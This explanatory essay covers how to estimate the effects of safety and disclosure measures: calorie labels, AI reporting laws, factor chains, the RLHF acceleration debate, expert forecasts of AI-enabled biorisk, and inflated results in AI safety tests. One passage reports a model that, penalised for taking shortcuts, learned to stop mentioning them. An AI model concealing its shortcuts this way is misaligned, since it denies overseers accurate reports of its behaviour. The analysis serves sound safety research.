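Calorie labels on menus have a similarly small effect. The 2025 Cochrane review, which combined 25 studies, found that they reduce the calories people select by 1.8%, or 11 kilocalories in a meal of 600. An older analysis by Sinclair and colleagues, which *The effects of policy actions to improve population dietary patterns* summarises, had reported that calorie numbers alone "did not have the intended effect". It estimated a reduction of 31 kilocalories, with a p-value of 0.35, which implies a 95% interval from a reduction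 of about 96 to an increase of about 34. The analysis was therefore too imprecise to establish whether the labels work, and its interval includes the later estimate.

In the same analysis, labels that also helped people interpret the number, for example by putting it in context, reduced the calories selected by 67 (interval 18 to 117). This resembles the British chatbot experiment, where telling people only that the chatbot was an AI had little effect, but explaining what it was trying to do had a clear effect. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the two intervals for calorie labels overlap and Sinclair and colleagues compared different studies.

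Food policy also offers a precedent for using such numbers. The British government used an effect size from an earlier Cochrane review in its impact assessment for compulsory calorie labels in restaurants, as *Energy (calorie) labelling for healthier selection and consumption of food or alcohol* describes. Officials could then compare the expected benefit with the cost before changing the law.

### Effects that experiments on users leave out

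Supporters of disclosure can reply that its main purpose was never to change how people react to a label. Every experiment described above changed only the label and kept the chatbot, message or image the same. This is the right way to isolate a label's effect on readers, but a disclosure law may also change the product.

Schneier makes this argument about data breaches. A company that has to announce a breach bears more of the harm, including embarrassment, so it has a reason to spend more on preventing the next one. Customers benefit even if they throw away the notification letter. Similarly, a restaurant might serve a smaller portion rather than print an alarming calorie count next to the dish.

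The British experiment gives a hint of how this could work for chatbots. People who saw the statement of intent found the campaign's methods less acceptable, by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale, and supported stronger penalties against it, by 0.35 points. A campaign that expects this reaction might not use a covertly persuasive chatbot at all, which would reduce the effect on its audience to zero rather than to 6.3 points. But it might also hide the chatbot better. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less, which gives honest users of AI a reason not to disclose it.

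Disclosure rules can also work through enforcement. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that breaks the companion law, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, and California lets injured users sue. Once a company has published its procedures, regulators, courts, journalists and researchers can check whether it followed them. Rijsbosch and colleagues did this when they compared the platforms' labelling policies with what the platforms actually labelled.

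Disclosure rules could work by changing what companies do as well as what users do, and both effects need to be measured. Studies that compare whole states capture them together. The estimated effects of breach laws are small, even though they include companies' responses. These estimates may be too low, since a company with customers in every state would probably improve its security everywhere once a few large states had passed a law, which would also benefit the states without one. Kesari argues in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* that these laws should not be treated as one measure. Some only inform consumers, while others also require notice to regulators or let people sue, and an average over all of them could hide a few that work well.

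### Reporting duties on AI developers

Indirect effects matter most for laws that make AI developers report on safety, because few ordinary users will read the reports. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out what developers should document for regulators and for companies that build on their models.

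No published study appears to have measured how much any of these rules reduces accidents or misuse. Such a study would be hard to do because the laws are new, the outcomes they are meant to prevent are rare, and the same few companies fall under all three sets of rules, which leaves no similar group for comparison. Several of these companies had also published safety frameworks before any law required it, so the effect of the laws is only what they add to those frameworks.

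Individual cases can at least show how disclosure could improve safety. In a published safety report, Google described the training run in which a penalty for shortcuts taught a model to stop mentioning them, and other developers can now avoid the same mistake. But it is unclear whether Google would have released those figures without any legal duty to do so, or how many developers would otherwise have made the mistake.

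Researchers could learn more by measuring intermediate steps. They could count how many incidents reported to a regulator would not have become public otherwise, how many of those reports lead a company to change something, and how often a company corrects an error that outside experts found in its safety report. These figures would not measure how many accidents the laws prevent. But if all of them stayed near zero for several years, it would be hard to argue that the laws had much effect.

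The usefulness of the reports will also depend on what companies have to put in them. From July 2027, California will require companion chatbot companies to report how many times they referred a user to a crisis service, and Washington's law has a similar rule. Suppose two companies each report 10,000 referrals, each for a different user. Their reports would look the same even if 11,000 of the first company's users had expressed suicidal thoughts and it referred 91% of them, while 100,000 of the second company's users had and it referred only 10%.

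Subramanian (2026), in *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety*, points out that Washington does not require companies to publish their failure rates or how they test their safeguards. California's bill originally included outside audits, which might have produced such figures, but legislators replaced them with self-reporting. A company could estimate its failure rate by having trained reviewers read a random sample of conversations, under strict privacy protections, and count the users in danger whom the system missed.

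## Estimate the size when no experiment is possible

Nobody can test reporting laws such as California's SB 53 in a trial, so anyone who wants to know their effect has to estimate it. The usual method is to split the effect into factors that are easier to judge separately, then multiply them.

### A chain of factors

Suppose a safety group is deciding whether to draft and campaign for a bill requiring AI developers to protect their models against theft. The group hopes to prevent an AI disaster that would cost $10 billion. It makes five estimates and believes each could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction.

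| Factor | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bill passes | 20% | 7% to 60% |
| Share of developers it covers | 30% | 10% to 90% |
| Fall in thefts at those developers | 25% | 8% to 75% |
| Share of the risk that comes from stolen models | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| Chance of the disaster in a given year | 1% | 0.3% to 3% |

The first four factors multiply to 0.0015, so the campaign would remove 0.15% of the risk on average. Multiplying by the fifth gives a reduction of 0.0015 percentage points a year, which would avoid $150,000 in expected losses each year, or $1.5 million if the law lasts ten years. A campaign that costs $500,000 therefore looks worthwhile. A legislator deciding how to vote would leave out the first factor and get an effect five times as large.

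The range around the answer is much wider than the range around any one factor. If all five estimates were too high by a factor of 3, the answer would be too high by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. Independent errors partly cancel, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 3 is a step of ln 3, about 1.10, up or down. The squares of independent errors add up, so the typical error of the sum is √5 × 1.10 = 2.46, which means the answer is typically off by a factor of e^2.46, or about 12. The law could save between about $130,000 and $17.5 million over its ten years, so the campaign might waste most of its money or repay it 35 times over.

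Even if the group did more research and learned the exact share of developers covered, the other four factors would still leave the answer uncertain by a factor of 9.

A wide range also raises the mean. If each range in the table has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the mean of the possible savings is up to three times the central estimate, because the high values are much further from the centre than the low ones. Most of that mean comes from unlikely cases in which several factors are high together.

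### How chains go wrong

Leaving out a factor usually makes the estimate too large. If half of the thieves could do the same damage with a model that anyone can download, the bill prevents half as much harm as the table implies. Leaving out a path can make the estimate too small or too large. For example, another country might copy the law, which would prevent more harm, or stricter security might keep out the independent researchers who find flaws, which would reduce the benefit.

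Counting a factor like coverage twice makes the estimate too small. Suppose the 25% came from a study of the whole industry, including developers that a similar law did not cover. That figure would already account for incomplete coverage, so multiplying it by 30% would make the result less than a third of what it should be.

Factors can also depend on each other, so we have to estimate each one on the assumption that all the earlier ones have come true. The bill may pass only after amendments that weaken it, as California's companion chatbot bill did when it lost its outside audits. If the version that can pass would lower thefts by only 5%, the third factor is 5%, even if the original draft might have lowered them more.

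The errors may be correlated even when the factors are not, since someone who overrates what laws can do will probably be too optimistic in several rows. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the answer is uncertain by a factor of about 70, compared with 12 if the errors were independent.

A copying mistake can outweigh all of this. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, used 0.75% as the forecasting group Samotsvety's probability of an AI catastrophe. A member of the group later pointed out that its figure had been 25%, 33 times as high. Hazem suspects that the number was included unchecked while Claude was helping to find sources.

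### Did research on human feedback speed up dangerous AI?

Safety researchers also have to make such estimates about their own work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers that would score well. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a first step towards aligning more powerful systems. RLHF also helped turn language models into products, including ChatGPT, and critics said the research had therefore brought dangerous AI closer.

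Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, answered that harder alignment problems are difficult to work on until someone has built the basic solution. On the harm, Christiano argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became profitable. Slowing AI by keeping it less useful would also cause a more abrupt jump later. In a footnote added later, Christiano made a "wild" guess that the work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

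A critic in the comments thought this was far too low. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and the critic estimated that it added about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, most of it due to RLHF. Christiano objected that if every important event got that much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the actual total, and he asked how large total AI investment was.

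The critic guessed that investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion. By that definition, Christiano was happy to agree that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion, because that was an increase of only 2–5%. Although $10 billion sounds enormous, he estimated that an increase of this size would bring powerful AI only one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted just one year. As a rough check, if progress were proportional to investment, one year of 2–5% more investment would gain 1 to 2.6 weeks, and diminishing returns would reduce that.

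They still disagreed about other inputs. The critic thought the new money would go towards advanced AI more directly than most AI investment does, making it three to five times as harmful. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

| Input | Christiano | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's effect on AI investment | 2–5% more | 2–5% more |
| Harm per dollar, compared with other AI investment | No adjustment given | 3–5 times |
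| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| Share of ChatGPT's effect due to RLHF | Small | At least half |
| Would others have developed RLHF soon? | Yes | Doubtful |

The last two rows matter because ChatGPT's effect differs from the effect of research on RLHF. By the critic's figures, RLHF accounts for at least 4–8 weeks. If Christiano's "small" share means a tenth, RLHF accounts for less than three days, even before allowing for others who would have developed it. The estimates differ more than twentyfold, about equally because of how much ChatGPT mattered and how much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT.

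ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, and the critic raised the estimate of its impact by half. The rapid growth is good evidence that ChatGPT mattered, but it doesn't show whether RLHF was the reason. Christiano gave more weight to the chat interface, the easy access, and a public that had not noticed how good language models already were than to RLHF.

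In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that insulted and threatened users. The critic believed that Sydney had been trained without RLHF and took its behavior as proof that the alternatives to RLHF were not good enough to sell. Others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. It could also search the web, which gave users new ways to provoke it. Sydney differed from ChatGPT in so many ways that it is weak evidence about RLHF.

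By the middle of 2023, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all using RLHF in their chatbots. Christiano was right that companies would adopt it once it was profitable, but by then they had all seen ChatGPT succeed. DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT came out. But the Sparrow team included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, so Sparrow doesn't show what would have happened without the safety researchers.

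A company could measure one input by experiment. It could train two copies of a model, one with RLHF and one on good example conversations, and randomly assign them to users. That would show how much RLHF adds to a product, though not how investors would have reacted in 2022.

### Would others have done it anyway?

If someone else would have done the same work six months later, the effect of doing it now is that the world has it six months earlier, though people often treat that effect as zero. Christiano suggested measuring ChatGPT's effect by how much investment it moved forward and by how long. For the theft bill, the effect is the change in its chance of passing. If another group's campaign would have given the bill a 15% chance, the first group adds only 5 points, and its estimate falls to a quarter of what it was.

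The argument also applies to the benefits, since work that others would soon have done is worth less. The critic recalled safety researchers arguing that RLHF might well not have happened without them. Christiano replied that someone would have developed it eventually, and that the benefit came from doing it earlier. Companies would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially, he argued, but starting before then let researchers move on to the next problem sooner. That defence works only if the head start was useful. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up work did not succeed with models of GPT-3's size, so researchers could perhaps have waited.

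The AI safety company Conjecture rejected the argument in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It argued that few people were working at the cutting edge of machine learning, and that they were under little market pressure before ChatGPT, so an idea that seems obvious to one researcher may not occur to another for years. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step. A small group of hobbyists knew about the technique for a few years before AI companies began to train models to reason this way.

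Conjecture also argued that AI progress is exponential at first, so a small early push has large effects later. The effect on capabilities does grow, but every later level of capability arrives sooner by the same amount of time. If capabilities double every year and a discovery raises them by 2%, a dangerous level arrives log₂(1.02) years earlier, or about ten days, even if it is twenty years away. An early push changes the date by more only if it also makes progress faster from then on. With growth 1% faster, a danger ten years away arrives about five weeks sooner. The critic's worry about a race between companies is harder to dismiss because it concerns faster growth.

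Conjecture's best point is that many researchers can make the same excuse. If a hundred of them each bring powerful AI four days closer, together they bring it more than a year closer. Christiano's guess of a few days was for someone among the hundred people who had sped up AI most, so the typical safety researcher probably speeds it up much less. But if two safety researchers would each have made the same discovery without the other, each can truthfully say that holding back alone would have changed nothing, even though the discovery would have come later if both had held back. The argument that someone else would have done the work anyway is therefore sound when the others are companies that would go ahead regardless, but not when they are colleagues who could be persuaded to hold back for the same reasons.

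This reasoning applies to jobs as well as discoveries. *Assessing the impact of safety work*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an AI company will pay for safety work that protects its business, so someone who takes such a job adds only the difference between their work and what the next candidate would have done. They may even do slight harm if an equally good replacement would have cost more, because the company can spend the savings on building AI faster. The essay accepts that this applies much less to work that lowers the risk of extinction but has little commercial value.

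### What one more career is worth

A post on the same forum, *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, estimates how much one more person in the field lowers the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Its unit, the microdoom, is a one-in-a-million change in that probability. The model assumes that 350 people work on AI safety, that the ideal number is 100,000, and that reaching the ideal would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. It also assumes that the reduction grows with the logarithm of the workforce, so each new person adds less than the one before. The effect of person number 351 is then

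0.2 × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) = 0.2 × 0.002853 / 11.513 = 0.0000496

or 49.6 microdooms, which the post gives as 49. Changing the inputs one at a time shows which of them matter.

| Inputs | Microdooms averted by one more person |
|---|---|
| As in the post | 49.6 |
| 3,500 people instead of 350 | 5.0 |
| A 2-point reduction instead of 20 | 5.0 |
| An ideal of 10 million people instead of 100,000 | 35.4 |

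Making the workforce ten times larger makes the answer about ten times smaller, because ln((n + 1)/n) is very close to 1/n. A career lasts decades, so someone who joins a fast-growing field may spend most of their career closer to the second row than the first. The ideal size hardly affects the answer, even though it is the input people would find hardest to guess.

The logarithm also implies that the first 350 people have already lowered the risk of existential catastrophe by about 10 points, since ln(350)/ln(100,000) is 0.51. The post does not point this out. The figure of 49 depends on the same assumption, so anyone who doubts the 10-point reduction has reason to doubt that figure too.

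The post calls its models "extremely naive and simple" and says they assume a risk from AI above 20%. In one alternative model, growing the field from 350 to 10,000 people lowers the risk linearly by 10 percentage points, so each added person averts 10 microdooms. In the other, the present 350 people have already lowered the risk by 10 points and a tenth of them did 90% of the good, so the median person averts 31 microdooms and the mean is 286. That mean is 10 points divided by 350, an average over people already in the field, so it is weak evidence of how much one more person would add.

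The post notes that all three versions give at least one microdoom per person. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because each version assumes a total reduction of 10 or 20 percentage points, and the post offers no evidence for those figures. None of the versions accounts for people who make matters worse, as critics say of work on RLHF, or who take a job that an equally good candidate would have filled.

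Commenters also objected that most research has little influence, that some of it would have appeared later anyway, and that its effects fade. One reader pointed out that the unit can mislead because it measures total risk over all time. Two people who agree on how much a project lowers the risk this decade may still disagree a hundredfold on its microdooms if one expects the danger to last a hundred times as long. A commenter on a similar model, *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, accepted that returns diminish on average but thought the true shape of the curve was extremely hard to determine, and that in places an extra person might even add more than the one before.

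### Asking experts what safeguards would do

Where there is nothing to measure, researchers can collect and combine the judgements of people who know the subject, which is called expert elicitation. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 forecasters with strong records, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. Participants then estimated how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change that chance. The median experts' answers below are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

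| Scenario | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

One safeguard is for AI companies to keep their models closed and protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). The other is a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together they lower the forecast by 0.85 points, about two thirds of the total risk and nearly nine tenths of the increase due to AI.

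The experts disagree widely, which these medians don't show. The confidence intervals in the institute's charts indicate how much the median might change with a different panel, not how far apart the experts are. In a later survey by Parry and colleagues, the median answer to a similar question was also 0.3%, but a quarter of the respondents answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more. A safeguard that removes two thirds of the risk has 200 times the absolute effect if the risk is 1% rather than 0.005%. Subtracting one median from another also may not give the effect that the typical expert expects, because the expert in the middle may be a different person in each scenario.

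Two checks on such forecasts found errors in opposite directions. Most participants in the 2025 study expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. In Parry and colleagues' survey, respondents greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. They predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%, although the groups were too small to be sure that virologists were worse at forecasting than the others.

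After learning the results, the respondents lowered their median outbreak forecast only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their answers moved closer together. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so conformity may explain some of the agreement. Nobody can check the outbreak forecasts soon enough to be useful, since an event with a 0.3% yearly chance happens about once every 330 years.

The lack of past cases is a particular problem in biology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on cyberattacks can draw on decades of breach reports, while experts on biological attacks have to reason about events that have not happened. Suitable experts are also scarce and expensive, and few understand both AI and the danger in question, according to the workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Some researchers use language models to simulate experts, but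 benchmarks comparing human and AI forecasters have not yet covered the technical questions that matter most here.

Researchers can ask experts to estimate each factor in a chain instead of the final risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does this and, to reduce overconfidence, has every expert give a range as well as a best guess. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) built a chain with six parameters for epidemics started by a lone attacker or a very small group. If AI could coach such people in both laboratory work and planning, and nobody added safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%).

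The two estimates share several uncertain inputs, such as the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, so an error in one of these inputs raises or lowers both estimates together. The ratio between the estimates, about 7, is therefore more reliable than either estimate alone, and the overlap between their ranges doesn't mean the increase could easily be zero. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%, a ratio of 6. But they had seen Righetti's analysis, and Righetti also co-wrote the 2025 survey, so the agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than agreement between people who had worked separately.

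## Correct estimates that are likely to be too large

People who estimate the effect of a safeguard usually start from published results, which tend to overstate effects. Researchers are more likely to write up a study that found an effect, journals more likely to accept it, and readers more likely to remember it. Each of these steps favours studies that overestimated the effect by chance. When other teams repeat the experiments, they usually find smaller effects. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe two large replication projects. In psychology, the repeated effects were about half the original size. In cancer biology, the team managed to repeat only 50 of 193 experiments, and the effects in those 50 were 85% smaller on average.

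### How a significance filter inflates an effect

Suppose a change to training lowers a model's misalignment rate by 2 percentage points, from about 20%. A developer who runs 800 test cases on each version will measure the change with a standard error of 2 points. To be significant, the estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or 3.92 points. An accurate estimate of 2 points would therefore not be significant, and any estimate that is significant will be at least 1.96 times the size of the true effect.

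In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) define the exaggeration ratio as the average size of the significant estimates, ignoring their sign, divided by the true effect. In the example, the estimate has a 16.9% chance of being above 3.92 points and a 0.15% chance of being below −3.92, so the power is about 17%. The significant estimates average 5.0 points, which is 2.5 times the true effect.

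The table repeats the calculation for other true effects, with the same standard error of 2 points.

| True effect (points) | Power | Average size of significant estimates (points) | Exaggeration ratio | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 80% | 6.3 | 1.1 | Almost none |
| 4 | 52% | 5.5 | 1.4 | Almost none |
| 2 | 17% | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1% |
| 1 | 8% | 4.8 | 4.8 | 9% |

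The significant estimates average about 5 or 6 points whether the true effect is 1 point or 5.6 points, so someone who sees only a significant 5-point reduction from a test of this size learns very little about the true size of the effect.

Outside knowledge can help identify estimates that are likely to be too large. Gelman and Carlin discuss a study that reported a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different points in their menstrual cycle. Polls showed Barack Obama's support varying by only 7 points over the whole 2012 campaign, so Gelman and Carlin considered 2 points to be at the upper end of what was plausible. With a true effect of 2 points and the study's standard error of 8.1 points, a statistically significant result would exaggerate the size of the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average and would have the wrong sign 24% of the time.

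We can use the ratio as a warning about a type of study, but not to correct a particular result. Dividing a reported 5 points by 2.5 gives 2 points only because we assumed a true effect of 2 points to get the 2.5. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, notes that Gelman has since said such calculations have rhetorical value but that he would not use them in practice, although the 2014 paper recommended them more forcefully. Small studies are also not biased in themselves. If researchers reported every result, the overestimates and underestimates would cancel out on average.

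### Nudges in journals and in government

The best evidence of how much selection matters comes from nudges, which are small changes to how people receive information or make a choice, such as a reminder or a simpler letter. Warning labels and phishing lessons work similarly. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials from academic journals with every comparable trial run by two large units that test nudges for American government agencies. The units kept records of all their trials, so nobody could leave out the disappointing ones.

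| | Academic journals | Government units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 241 |
| Median number of people who received each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect a typical trial could detect with 80% power | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Average share who took the desired action without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average increase from a nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

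In the journals, papers whose best result just passed the significance threshold outnumbered those that just missed it by more than four to one. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that trials without a significant result were one-tenth as likely to be written up and published. They calculate that the journal average would have been 3.9 points without this selection, so selective publication explains 60–70% of the gap. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges, such as the greater personal contact in the academic ones. The 3.9-point estimate has a standard error of 1.9, so the share due to selection is quite uncertain.

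*Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022) identified another problem with the 8.7-point average. The three largest effects all came from one experiment with organic bananas in a Swedish supermarket. Telling shoppers that the organic bananas cost no more than other brands seemed to raise their share of sales from 25% to 76%, but the researchers had compared sales with the previous week's instead of with those of a randomly chosen group. Without the paper that reported this experiment, the journal average falls to 6.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos accepted the lower figure and pointed out that it is still far above 1.4.

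Even a large, honestly run trial can overstate an effect if it measures too narrow an outcome. *Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studied COVID-19 vaccination reminders that a Californian healthcare provider sent its patients. Within four weeks, the reminders raised vaccinations at the provider's own sites by 2.8 percentage points. When the researchers counted vaccinations anywhere in California, the increase was 1.0 point, and after eight weeks this statewide increase was 0.05 points and no longer statistically significant. Most of the people who seemed to respond would have been vaccinated somewhere else or a little later. Vaccinating people a few weeks earlier is worth something in a pandemic, but much less than vaccinating people who would otherwise have gone without.

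Saccardo and colleagues argue that both such substitution and differences in how motivated people already were help explain the gap between academic and government trials, even after allowing for selective publication. If they are right, correcting only for selective publication will leave many estimates too high.

### The hygiene grades that seemed to cut food poisoning

Selection also affects which studies become famous. Most research on disclosure rules, such as those for calorie labels, finds small or mixed effects. An exception was a 2003 study by Jin and Leslie, which found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% after Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants in January 1998. Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted similar grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader,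 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the result in 61% of the identifiable debates over adoption.

The original study compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data to 1983–2009 and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California just before the study period. Cases peaked around 1994 and then fell for years. Northern California had no such outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the rest of the state made the fall in Los Angeles look like an effect of the grades.

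Neighbouring Orange County did not grade its restaurants, yet its salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues applied the original statistical model to the Southern California counties other than Los Angeles, as if they had introduced grades in 1998, and found about the same "effect".

Jin and Leslie accepted that the two areas had followed similar trends, but suggested that the grades in Los Angeles might have improved hygiene across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho replied in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (2019) that the region covers 55,000 square miles and that the decline began four years before the grades. The supposed effect also appeared everywhere within the first three months of 1998, although inspectors visited each restaurant only once or twice a year. A much better explanation is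 an outbreak that investigators traced mainly to one large egg ranch.

This removes the evidence for a 20% reduction, but it doesn't show that hygiene grades have no effect. Los Angeles averaged only 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year, and the numbers vary so much that even a true 20% reduction would be hard to detect. Ho and colleagues discovered this when they tried to plan a randomised trial of grades in Seattle. They did not re-examine the original study's other findings, that grades raised inspection scores and influenced where people ate.

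### Sources of inflation in tests of AI models

Developers can test AI models cheaply, so they can use large samples, but they can also easily try many things and report the best result. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives the example of someone choosing among 8 models and 5 prompts with a test of 30 questions. Suppose all 40 combinations have a true accuracy of 70%. If chance affects each combination's score independently, the highest score will be about 87% on average. If they all answered the same 30 questions, their scores would be partly correlated, so the highest score would be inflated by less, but it would still be too high.

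Estimates of relative reduction are also very uncertain when failures are rare. If a safeguard lowers failures from 10 in 1,000 runs to 5 in another 1,000, its developer can report that it "halves the failure rate", but the 95% confidence interval runs from an 83% reduction to a 46% increase.

Comparing a new method with a weak alternative exaggerates its benefit. If a new kind of training lowers a model's misalignment rate from 20% to 8%, the gain is 12 percentage points compared with doing nothing. But if the developer could have reached 11% by tuning its existing method with the same care, the new method adds only 3 points. The same problem arises when the new method gets more data, computing power or attempts than the existing one.

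Another common mistake is to treat related prompts as independent. A test of 1,000 prompts may consist of 50 scenarios, each worded in 20 ways. If the results for two wordings of a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 95. The true standard error is then 3.2 times the one calculated by assuming independence. A researcher who used the smaller figure to compare two equally safe models, each on its own set of scenarios, would find a "significant" difference more than half the time, instead of 5% of the time.

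The format of a benchmark's questions can change a model's safety score more than many safety measures do. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, with 60,112 scored answers in the main experiment. In a smaller experiment, models answered the same questions either by choosing from a list or in their own words. Scores were higher when models used their own words, by 19.6 points on questions about sycophancy and 4.8 points on questions about social bias. The two formats also needed different scoring methods, so these gaps don't mean that the models behaved more safely. But a developer who changed the format between two versions of a model could report a large improvement that came entirely from the test.

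Gringras also varied the scaffold, the software around a model that organises its work. Two common scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than 2 points. A third, which splits a question into parts and gives them to separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). This scaffold usually dropped the list of possible answers when it split the question, so it also changed the question format. The effect also varied widely between models. With this scaffold, the sycophancy score of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 16.8 points while that of Llama 4 rose by 18.8. A score for a model tested alone may therefore be a poor guide to how a product built on it will behave.

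Many developers use another AI model to score the answers. These judges tend to favour long and confident answers, so a change that only makes a model wordier can look like an improvement in safety. Researchers often defend an AI judge by showing that it agrees closely with people. But Arawjo found that for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias looks significant.

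Researchers can correct for this by having people score a random sample of the answers and subtracting the judge's average error. Suppose a judge rates 80% of an old model's answers as safe and 88% of a new model's. If, compared with people's ratings, the judge's figure is 2 points too high for the old model and 7 points too high for the new one, the gain is 3 points instead of 8. The corrected gain is less precise because it also depends on the small sample that people scored.

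### From a reported gain to an expected one

The simplest protection is to test again. A developer who has picked the best of 40 combinations can run it on new questions, and its score will fall back to about 70% if the lead was luck. Preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, makes it harder to choose a flattering outcome afterwards. Researchers can still change their plans, but readers can see the changes. Gringras, for example, had registered a set of questions about sycophancy, realised that they tested factual recall, and added a new set in a public addendum.

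A stricter significance threshold reduces false positives but can make the estimates that pass it more exaggerated. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new causal claims, and cites evidence that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences replicate. In the example with a true effect of 2 points and a standard error of 2, the stricter threshold would raise the exaggeration ratio from 2.5 to 3.2, because only larger estimates would pass. Keeping 80% power at that threshold requires about 70% more cases. The paper also recommends reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals, which help most if researchers publish them whether or not the result is significant.

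When a fresh test isn't possible, we can shrink the estimate towards the results of similar measures. Let *d* be the reported effect and *s* its standard error. Let *m* be the average true effect of similar measures, and *t* the standard deviation of those true effects. If both the errors and the true effects are roughly normally distributed, the best estimate is

m + w(d − m), where w = t²/(t² + s²)

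The weight *w* is close to 1 for a very precise study and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

Suppose a company tests a browser warning meant to stop staff from pasting confidential files into public chatbots. In this invented trial, with about 280 people in each group, the warning lowers the share who do so from 40% to 30%, a reduction of 10 points with a standard error of 4. Similar warnings have lowered such behaviour by 3 points on average, and their true effects have a standard deviation of 3. The weight on the trial result is therefore 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36, and the estimate shrinks to 3 + 0.36 × 7 = 5.5 points. The company then adjusts for differences between the trial and ordinary use.

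| Step | Assumption | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported result | The trial was sound, and everyone in the warning group saw the warning | 10 |
| Similar measures | They average 3 points, with a standard deviation of 3 | 5.5 |
| Coverage | 80% of staff use a browser that can show the warning | 4.4 |
| Compliance | 60% of those staff leave it switched on, which the trial required | 2.6 |
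| Substitution | A quarter of the people it stops use their phones instead, which the trial did not record | 2.0 |

The company should therefore expect the share to fall from 40% to about 38%. With 10,000 employees, that means 200 fewer people pasting confidential files, instead of the 1,000 one would expect from the trial alone.

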